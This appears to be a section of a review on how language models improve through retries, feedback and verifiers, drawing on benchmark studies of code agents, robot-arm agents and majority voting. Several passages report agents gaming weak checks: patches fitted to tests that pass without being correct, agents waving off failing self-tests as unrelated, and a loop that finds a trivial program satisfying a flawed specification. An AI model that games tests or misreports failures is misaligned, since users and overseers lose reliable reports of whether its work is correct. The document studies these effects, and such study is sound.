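The advice helped, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. It seems to have worked as general guidance for the task, which the model could have received before its first attempt. In a separate test on 700 scenes, including guidance in the first prompt raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. With this prompt, the model solved 92.4% of the scenes within six attempts, compared with 89.6% when it received matched advice only after failures. That difference could be due to chance.

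Editing the old program did far worse than either blind resampling or writing a new program with the same advice. This is consistent with the model anchoring strongly on the old program, though the editing prompt also gave it a different instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had little to gain from advice and recovered 52 of 55 failures both with and without it. In a task where the arm had to hold a nut by its rim, wrongly advising the model to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

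Agents that spend a long time reading a codebase before they edit it lose more work in a fresh start. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that a restart from nothing throws away that exploration. *PAUSE* (2026) tested a compromise on SWE-bench Verified that returns a failed run to the point just before its first code edit, which keeps what the agent has read and removes its changes.

Continuing from that point without further help recovered only 9 of 223 failures. The agent may have settled on the wrong diagnosis before it edited anything, or these tasks may have been too hard for it. With a new repair plan, a failed run could still be a useful starting point. Choosing between resuming it and starting again then meant trading off cost against the number of tasks recovered.

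Rewording the task is another way to change the starting point. Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, had a model rewrite each programming problem with a new story and different wording but the same required inputs and outputs. The model then attempted each version once instead of the original several times.

Trying new wordings can help even if they are no easier on average. Repeated attempts at one wording all share its advantages or disadvantages, so a confusing wording lowers the chance of success on every attempt. Using several wordings makes it less likely that every attempt has the same disadvantage, which helps for the same reason that variation in difficulty lowers pass@k.

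Dalal and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on 60 competition problems from APPS. With ten attempts, rewording the problems raised Claude's score only from 44.1% to 44.6%, possibly because the model had seen the originals in training. The gain was larger, from 40.8% to 44.7%, when the baseline used a reworded version instead of the original. With the same kind of baseline, o3-mini's score rose from 72.9% to 74.6%. These comparisons use equal numbers of solutions but don't count the extra work of rewriting the problems. About 6% of the rewritten coding problems were also not equivalent to the originals.

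Rewording might even make some apparently impossible tasks solvable. In the mathematical model that Dalal and colleagues use, a new wording raises or lowers the success probability by a random amount of up to 0.2, but never takes it below 0 or above 1. A task with no chance of success in its original wording then has an average success rate of 5% when reworded, and a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, each with a new wording. These figures assume that wording matters as much for impossible tasks as for others. In the experiment on the original APPS problems, rewording raised success rates slightly on the hardest tasks and tended to lower them on the rest.

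## What must feedback tell the model?

Suppose a robot arm has to put two blue cubes into a blue box, and the box has a transparent lid that hardly shows in the camera images. The agent controlling the arm lowers each cube until it stops, then lets go, leaving both cubes on the lid. The agent's next attempt depends on how much it learns about the failure.

| Feedback | Example | What it can change |
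| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The original request again | Only the random draws |
| Right or wrong | "The attempt failed" | The agent can drop its answer or plan |
| Measured error | "Two goal conditions are unmet" | The agent can see how far off it is, and sometimes in which direction |
| Cause | "A clear lid covers the box" | The agent can replace a false belief |
| Remedy | "Push the lid off first" | The agent only has to carry out a plan, not find one |

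Telling a model only that its answer is wrong helps more when the model is likely to repeat that answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and the rejected answer with probability q. If it then avoids the rejected answer and the relative probabilities of its other answers stay the same, its chance of success on the next attempt is p/(1 − q). A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 4% of the time would go from 4% to 40%. If each of its wrong answers instead has a probability of about 1%, ruling one out raises the chance of success only from 4% to 4.04%.

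A measured error can narrow the search faster. When the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, "wrong" removes one possibility, while "too high" can remove half of them, and ten such replies are enough to find the number. Naming the cause can add a fact that neither the prompt nor the model's training contained, such as the lid on this particular box.

### Slips and traps

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark published in November, uses the lid task and 39 others to study how agents learn from failure. It distinguishes slips from traps. A slip is a small error in execution, such as a missed grasp, and the same plan may well work the next time. In a trap, the same plan fails every time. For example, one task has a key that turns only counterclockwise, and most agents first try to turn it clockwise.

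These are simulated robot tasks, each designed to contain a trap. Xie and colleagues made three versions of each task and checked every version with two scripts. The script written with knowledge of the trap completed the task, while the one that used the ordinary strategy failed. The results show how well agents recover from traps, but not how common traps are in ordinary work.

An agent gets camera images and readings of the arm's position, and it has up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, it is told that it failed but not why. In 34 of the tasks, the scene then returns to its starting state. On these tasks, Xie and colleagues compared agents that kept their history with new agents that started from the original task with no memory of earlier attempts. These memory-free retries are a form of blind resampling.

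GPT-6 Astra solved 45% of these tasks on its first attempt, 62% with two memory-free retries, and 86% with two retries that included history. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 44%, 58% and 79%. History also helped two weaker models, by 12.7 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Opus 5.5 failed 57 of the 102 task versions on its first attempt. Its first memory-free retry solved 19% of those, and its second solved 7% of the rest, which is the falling rate that blind resampling produces when tasks differ in difficulty. With its history, it solved 42% and then 36%, not far below its first-attempt rate of 44%. Xie and colleagues also tried giving it only parts of the record:

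| What Opus 5.5 could see on a retry | Solved by the first retry | Solved by the second retry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the original task | 11 of 57 | 14 of 57 |
| Earlier verdicts and camera images | 13 of 57 | 22 of 57 |
| Verdicts, images and robot readings | 20 of 57 | 29 of 57 |
| The whole session, with its own commands and reasoning | 24 of 57 | 36 of 57 |

The readings matter because they include facts such as the height at which the gripper stopped. Success rose by another seven tasks when the feedback also included the agent's own commands and reasoning, though that difference could be due to chance.

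The small code models in the previous section did worse when they saw their failed programs, but Opus 5.5 did better when it saw its failed attempts. This is probably partly because Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model, but the records also contain different information. A failed program without test output contains only what the model could have written again, whereas a failed attempt in an unfamiliar scene contains measurements of that scene.

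### Naming the cause

To find out what the agents were missing, Xie and colleagues collected failed first attempts at eight tasks whose traps involve misleading shapes or hidden physical properties. They gave a new agent running the same model the record of a failed attempt, one of four levels of feedback, and one retry. Each level of feedback added to the one before. The table shows how often the retry succeeded.

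| Feedback | Opus 5.5 (30 retries) | GPT-6 Astra (28 retries) | Sonnet 5.5 (36 retries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure only | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Measured error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Remedy | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Each model retried its own failures, so the columns are not directly comparable, but within each column all retries start from the same failures. Naming the cause of the failure raised the recovery rate for all three models. Opus 5.5's rate rose from 43% to 93%, so it could nearly always do the task when the feedback named the cause.

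An agent can have the evidence and still miss the cause, as happened in the lid task. On one retry, given only the verdict, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube and detected that it had stopped about 2 cm too high. It concluded that the cube had touched the front wall of the box and moved it inwards, but the cube stopped at the same height again. It spent its remaining moves on small shifts. No agent removed the lid in 36 attempts by four models.

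Another copy of Opus 5.5 got the same record with the cause added: "A cube released over that box stops on the lid at rim height." It tested this by lowering the empty gripper, which hit the obstruction. Without having been told how to move the lid, it pushed the lid off and put both cubes in the box.

The agents often mistook traps for slips. In 51% of the attempts where GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 missed the cause, they blamed their movements and adjusted speed, force or distance. In one task, a card with a weight hidden in one end tips off a shelf if that end comes out first. After this happened, the two models pulled out the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. Being told "failed" should have been enough here, since the card has only one other end to try, but the agents didn't conclude that they had chosen the wrong end.

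Sonnet 5.5 also had trouble carrying out the plan. It held the object on only 30% of its first grasps, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. A message about a hidden lid can't fix that, and even with the complete remedy, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 58% of the time.

It seems odd that feedback giving the remedy could work less well than feedback giving the cause. Xie and colleagues suggest, from the logs, that agents followed a prescribed sequence too rigidly and stopped adjusting to what they saw. But Opus 5.5's drop from 93% to 83% is three retries out of 30, and Sonnet 5.5's is one out of 36, so both could easily be chance. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some related evidence from tests on puzzles. More detailed feedback helped GPT-5-Thinking under two prompts, but made it steadily worse under a third, which asked it to reason step by step.

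An agent can also look for the cause itself. Asking Opus 5.5 to check every goal condition raised its success rate on the lid task and a similar task from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. Longer instructions did better. They told GPT-6.1-Sol to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and to change a decisive choice, rather than just speed or force, after a failure. Its success rate within three attempts across all 40 tasks rose from 75% to 90%, and it used about 30% fewer tokens. Xie and colleagues wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same tasks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

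### Feedback from ordinary tools

Outside a benchmark, usually no one knows why an attempt failed. The feedback comes from a program that rejects the attempt, and the program's designer has to decide what the message should include.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 50 text-based games and a limit of four model calls. Compared with the raw error, feedback that gave the error's location, the value found there and the allowed alternatives raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 42 for Llama 3.1 8B. Messages with only the location and value did about as well as the raw error, so nearly all of the gain came from the list of alternatives. Feedback in plain prose worked about as well as structured data.

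A list of allowed actions almost gives the model the fix. Like the general advice for robot programs in the previous section, the list could have been included in the first prompt, where it might have prevented many of the errors. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily come from learning from failure.

Knowing only the location of a bug can still help when the model knows what correct code looks like. *FLARE* (2026) added the line most likely to contain the bug to feedback that already included the results of running the code. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 50.3% to 54.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), where models plan for systems of several machines, all three models tested, including GPT-5, succeeded less often with a bare notice that something went wrong than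 with the full feedback.

A raw error message may contain most of what the model needs. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) compared two ways of repairing database queries. In one, an extra model call turned the database's error into written guidance for the repairing model. In the other, the repairing model received the error itself. The repaired queries produced exact matches on 20.9% of questions with the guidance and 19.9% with the raw error.

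A model reviewing its own work would also tend to be weakest at giving the kinds of feedback that helped most in LEAF. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, even commercial models were less than 65% accurate at telling correct records of problem-solving from incorrect ones. They were worse at identifying the cause of an error, and worse still at suggesting a fix.

### Hundreds of submissions

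Right-or-wrong feedback is the easiest kind to provide wherever a test suite or an answer key exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured its effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). The institute gave six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, up to 999 submissions per run. Each model had five runs per task with feedback and five without.

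Without feedback, the model received the same reply to every submission, "Your answer has been saved". With feedback, it learned whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In both conditions, the prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Runs also ended when the tokens ran out or when the model had submitted equivalent answers three or more times in a row.

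The table shows the gain from the first submission to the end of the run, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software issues | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

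Feedback had a statistically reliable effect on eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, feedback made little difference even though it was a score out of the available points, which measured how far the answer fell short.

The measured gains without feedback are larger than a user would see, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Like pass@k, this scoring relies on a grader with the answer key to pick out the correct submission.

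McFadyen and colleagues checked this by counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. In a small pilot, a model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the drop on some benchmarks.

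Hidden selection affects both columns of the table, so it doesn't explain why feedback helped so much on HLE. About 24% of first submissions there were correct. By the end, a correct answer had appeared in about 33% of runs without feedback and 50% with it. The questions were not multiple choice, so the models couldn't work through a list of options.

A likely reason is that being told "wrong" kept the models searching. Without feedback, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, which is consistent with it treating the problem as solved. But the study did not hold the number of submissions fixed, so we can't tell whether the models used information from each rejection or only made more attempts.

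### What one-shot scores leave out

The same study compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total token limit. The ten runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. The gain was 28.3 points on HealthBench and 18.9 on HLE, but only 2.8 to 6.3 on the other three, where a run has to use many tokens before it achieves anything. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten runs did better only when the total limit was above about 23 million tokens.

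This comparison also counts any correct submission, and it is biased towards the shorter runs in another way. Most unsolved runs ended with repeated answers before the budget ran out. A single long run therefore often left much of its budget unused, whereas ten independent runs had ten chances to settle on a different answer.

Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test covered only 12 problems. Starting fresh seems to help models that get stuck early but hurt those that can keep making progress.

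McFadyen and colleagues also compared the reach and reliability of newer and older models. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its runs, and reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Across the five benchmarks and a set of 71 hacking challenges, newer models had greater reach on all six sets and greater reliability on all except HealthBench. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six.

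On HLE, one-shot scores were about half of what the models achieved when they could resubmit with feedback. Raising the token limit from typical published levels to the study's maximum also added about 12 points on HLE and FrontierMath, but only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large token limits, so a small fixed limit can understate progress between generations.

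Which score matters depends on the user. Users who take the first answer get the one-shot score, while those with a reliable checker and money for many attempts get something closer to the highest score. The latter could include an attacker looking for a working exploit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, together with the rules for feedback and resubmission.

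### When models don't use good feedback

A model can still fail when feedback is detailed and accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions from nine collections. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback.

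The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared their accuracy with an estimated ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the ceiling. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

The detailed feedback raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy to 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with "The answer is wrong!". Maverick used the simpler message poorly on GPQA. The questions have four options, so it could have got every one right by the fourth attempt by ruling out rejected options, but it got only about 86% right in up to ten attempts. On other multiple-choice questions, too, the models often returned to one or two options that had already been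 rejected.

Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the collection, to "feedback resistance". The term covers any failure to act on clear and accurate feedback, so it doesn't distinguish a model that ignores a correction from one that understands it but can't carry it out. For example, no model scored above 20% on a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, but that could be due to a lack of skill, like Sonnet 5.5's trouble with grasping.

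Jiang and colleagues got better results by forcing the models to try new answers than by only raising the temperature. In each round, they drew 25 answers, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest. Accuracy rose but stayed below the ceiling. They found no link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. The study has no blind resampling baseline, so some of the early improvement may have come from the extra attempts alone.

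One possible mechanism, at least in small models, is the anchoring described in the previous section. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six models it tested became more likely to write exactly the same tool call once the failed call and its error message were in the record. At temperature 0, they copied the call word for word 19% of the time, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call, and the content of the error message did little to counter it.

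The 2025 tests used models that are now well behind the best, and later evidence on whether stronger models have overcome the problem is mixed. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (February 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 still failed to solve many hard reasoning problems after several rounds of feedback from a teacher model.

A test from September gave a much better result for the strongest models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that met exact conditions, such as a set number of words. A program reported every violation, including how many words to add or remove, and the model could revise its text up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the conditions in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with 56% for Qwen3 32B and 17% for Qwen3 1.7B.

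Size did not fully explain the results, because Llama 3.1 8B reached 76%. On the word-count tasks, it beat three models of similar or somewhat larger size by 43 to 77 points, even when it revised the same drafts as they did. Some models hardly responded to the feedback. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from ten fewer words to 20 more. Failed runs often returned to earlier drafts, as in the other studies.

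So the strongest models can follow exact feedback almost perfectly when the task needs no knowledge they lack, but this doesn't show how well they use feedback on problems they find hard to understand. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this, using 28 tasks that require reasoning about a specialised field. No model solved more than about 14% of them in five independent attempts. With critiques between attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50%. A gap that large is good evidence that the feedback added something new.

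But some of the new information may have been about the grading. Critiques written with access to the grading rubric helped models fix far more unmet requirements than critiques written without it. If a rubric lists points the question never asked for, a critique based on it gives the model information about what the grader wants. Adding those points is useful to a user with unstated wishes, but it isn't the same as correcting a mistake.

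Yen and colleagues also found that models differ greatly in how they use feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart with five independent attempts and 51.7 points apart when they received details of failed tests. On a set of complicated instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7. Some revisions ignored the feedback, and others fixed every problem it identified but broke a requirement the earlier answer had met. A model's pass@k score is therefore a poor guide to how well it performs in a feedback loop.

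### Errors the model never sees

All of this assumes that the feedback reaches the model. An agent acts through a scaffold, and if the scaffold doesn't pass an error back, the agent can't respond to it.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares records of the same models run in several scaffolds. In one task, the model Kimi K3 had to use the graphics program GIMP to move a text box in an image. In both scaffolds compared for this task, its script did not close GIMP, which then waited for input indefinitely. In PI, a scaffold that sets no time limit on commands, the command never returned, so Kimi received no further information and the run failed at the 40-minute deadline.

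The other scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script had no instruction to quit GIMP, found that the finished image already existed, checked it and passed. The run took 11 minutes. Kimi was somewhat lucky that the stalled command had already saved the image, but the failed run doesn't show that Kimi was unable to fix the mistake.

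Across two benchmarks, 34 runs in PI got stuck behind a command that never returned. A third scaffold, OpenHands, has the opposite problem, because it ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when the run ended, and the same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen.

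These failures can look like a lack of ability. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi scored 11% in both OpenHands and PI but 29% in openJiuwen. GPT-6 Astra, which usually sets its own time limits, scored highest in PI, at 60%. If a scaffold never shows the model a certain kind of error, blind retries will keep failing and the task will seem to be beyond the model's ability.

The scaffolds differ in many other ways, though, and each configuration ran each task only once. Li and colleagues note that connection errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. Its low score there reflects these errors as well as the loss of feedback. Rerunning the blocked tasks with only a time limit added would show how much each contributed.

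## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

A retry loop stops at the first answer that its verifier accepts, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones (f is no longer the fix rate here). At a task with success probability p, an attempt is right with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

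p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The table uses f = 2%. Its last two columns show how often the user ends up with a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

| Success probability | Accepted answer is right | Wrong answer after one attempt | Wrong answer after retrying until acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 2% | 66% |
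| 0 | 0% | 2% | 100% |

At p = 0.01, a single attempt nearly always fails, and the user knows it. Retrying until an answer is accepted hides these failures, because the loop always ends with an accepted answer, and two thirds of those answers are wrong. As a rule of thumb, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if p is greater than about f. Even with a limit of 50 attempts, an impossible task has a 64% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes.

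Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this problem for code with incomplete tests. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and judged correctness with HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. One program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

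Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy can't rise above the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

### Early and late passes

Users seldom know a task's success probability p, but the number of earlier failures is some evidence of it. On the split benchmark, with f = 2%, 98% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. This share falls to 84% on the second attempt and 73% on the third, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, the share would stay at 98%.

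Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false passes on HumanEval rose with the number of attempts, which they attribute to a "strongly bimodal" distribution of difficulty. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama 3.1 8B solves the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, 84% of first-attempt passes are correct, compared with 58% of second-attempt passes and 42% of third-attempt passes. The observed share of false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain.

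In the image-editing experiments of Cui and colleagues, a second judge confirmed 84% to 93% of the edits that passed on the first try, but only 51% to 75% of those that passed after a failure. These aren't exact error rates, because the second judge also makes mistakes. Its scores also feed into the judge that the loop uses, so a fully independent judge might confirm fewer.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, found a larger drop for code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 software issues. The first patch passed the model's test on 229 issues, and 50 of those patches (22%) failed the hidden tests. On the other 220 issues, a loop revised the patch or the test up to 15 times. This got 22 more patches to pass, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the hidden tests failed 33% of the patches that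 passed at first and 59% of those that passed only after the loop.

Refinement might be worse than resampling here, because a model that sees the test can fit its code to that test alone. But when Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told Claude only whether its code had passed, 13 of 18 late passes were still wrong. This suggests that hard issues and poor tests caused much of the drop, though the sample is small. A comparison with blind retries checked by the same tests would show how much refinement contributed.

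### Current agents and their tests

Weak tests remain a problem even as models improve. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On one Django issue, 25 patches didn't convert a password to text but passed anyway, because the original test tried only passwords that were already text.

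That 20% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, not f. The 30 agents also produced 3,959 patches that failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, the original tests accepted 36% of the wrong patches (f = 36%), far more than the 2% in the table above. Hard tasks need a lower f than easy ones, but their f doesn't seem to be lower. On a sample from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

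An agent's own tests can be weaker still. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as they built software features in several stages without seeing the results of hidden tests. The agent's last run of its own tests passed in 74% of stages. Of those stages, only 53% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, hardly more than the 50% of all stages that did. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed for about 77% of correct work and 70% of incorrect work.

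In the agents' own tests, 29% of passes were false after a stage that had succeeded, compared with 76% after a stage that had failed. This gap can arise without the tests getting worse, because agents got the next stage right 70% of the time after a success and 23% after a failure. If the two acceptance rates stay the same throughout, the formula gives 28% and 76% false passes.

The hidden tests seem to have been fair. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's own tests passed and covered every listed requirement, but the code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specifications explicitly stated the first requirement that the code broke, and in the rest it followed from the specifications or the existing code. As in intrinsic self-correction, an agent that misreads a requirement can repeat the misreading when it checks its work.

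### Majority voting as a checker

Where no tests exist, a majority vote can serve as the checker. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and scattered other answers the remaining 10%. A vote over 11 samples is right about 36% of the time, over 101 samples about 14%, and over 1,001 samples less than 0.1%. If the model instead gave the right answer 50% of the time and that wrong answer 40%, the same votes would be right about 64%, about 86%, and more than 99.9% of the time.

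More samples therefore make the vote better at finding the most common answer, whether or not it is right. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If there are m possible answers and the most common one leads the next by a probability of γ, a vote over K samples misses it with probability at most

(m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2).

Halving the lead means that the vote needs four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

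With enough samples, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of tasks on which the most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They find that the vote settles within a few dozen samples. Voting adds little on tasks that a model nearly always solves. On tasks that it solves once in a hundred tries, a good test suite could pick out the right answer, but a vote would almost certainly discard it. Voting helps most on tasks between these extremes, where a right answer that appears only 20% of the time can still win if each wrong answer is less common.

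In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The percentages of questions affected make the harm look larger than it is, because on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points.

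More worryingly, agreement was a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that drawing fewer samples doesn't solve the problem, because the most common answer is still wrong.

Stronger reasoning has mixed effects. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), reasoning makes a model wrong less often, but its remaining errors fall more often on the same wrong answer. The study also tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote. (Small models that choose among their own samples tend to do worse than a vote, as an earlier section showed.)

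### When the checker rejects a right answer

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem than false acceptances, because the model can keep sampling until a right answer gets through. That works if the rejections are random and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, every extra attempt is another chance of a false pass. If the verifier rejects a share r of right answers, p(1 − r) replaces p in both places where it stands alone in the formula:

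p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being right (p = 0.01) and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 2%). If the checker also rejects half of the right answers, the chance that an accepted answer is right falls from 34% to 20%.

Wrongful rejections are often systematic. A test that requires the reference solution's exact error message will fail every correct program with a different message, and the task will look impossible. The first version of Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had faults like this on 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers corrected these faults, but even without those tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the original total.

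Cui and colleagues checked their judge against two human annotators. The judge wrongly accepted 2.6% of all attempts and wrongly rejected 13.7%. Some of the persistent failures in their data may therefore be good edits that the judge repeatedly rejected.

During refinement, a false rejection can also ruin a right answer, because the model changes the answer after being told that something is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues got 22 late passes from Claude, and eight of them were right. One of those eight had been right before the loop started, and the loop broke two other patches that had been right, so the net gain was five right patches.

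Ignoring the checker does not solve the problem. In FeatureArc, 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test were correct, but the rest were wrong. In 321 of these 367 stages, the agents dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They ran the test on the starting code before doing so in only 23 of the 321.

### Better checks and fewer attempts

Stronger tests make accepted answers more reliable, but on harder tasks most accepted answers can still be wrong. If 1% of attempts are correct (p = 0.01), cutting the share of wrong answers that pass the tests (f) from 2% to 0.2% raises the chance that an accepted answer is right from 34% to 83%. At p = 0.001, that chance is only 33% even with f at 0.2%. Yu and colleagues strengthened their tests by having a model write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches,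 along with tests to catch them. This cost about $5 per strengthened task, but it started from a known correct fix, which a team facing a new bug doesn't have.

A second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each accept 2% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.04% of wrong answers. At p = 0.01, an answer that passed both would then be right 96% of the time. The second checker adds nothing if it accepts the same wrong answers as the first.

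Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, tested independent checkers on submissions from eight frontier models that were asked to move whole software projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system. Of 520 submissions, 88 passed an audit and every fixed test (on average, more than 6,000 per project). Six other agents then had an hour each to look for differences between the old and new versions, and found faults in 60 of the 88. To guard against false rejections, an objection counted only if it came with a test that passed on the original program and repeatedly failed on the new one. This safeguard is only possible when there is an original program to compare against.

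Limiting the number of attempts reduces false passes without changing the checker. Suppose a false pass does C times as much harm as a right answer does good. Another attempt is worth making only if a pass would be right with probability above C/(1 + C), even if attempts take no compute. For C = 4 the threshold is 80%, so on the split benchmark with f = 2% the loop should stop after two attempts. On HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit at C = 4 was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If false passes are harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero. Cui and colleagues suggest applying a stricter check to passes on late attempts, which would let the loop continue with less risk.

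Meir and colleagues prove that when many tasks are waiting, working in rounds yields more correct, accepted answers per attempt than staying with each task, even when the verifier makes mistakes, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The agents' own tests in FeatureArc barely met that condition.

A proof checker comes closest to eliminating false acceptances. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a proof accepted on the thousandth attempt is as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement it checks is the intended one. Suppose the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement, which should also have said that the output must contain the same items as the input. If the intended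 program is hard to write or prove correct, a loop that retries until the checker accepts is likely to find the empty-list program first.

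## Can search or training reach tasks that retries miss?

The checkers in the last section judged finished answers. If a checker can also judge unfinished work, a loop can keep the good parts of an attempt and may then solve tasks that retrying from scratch almost never solves.

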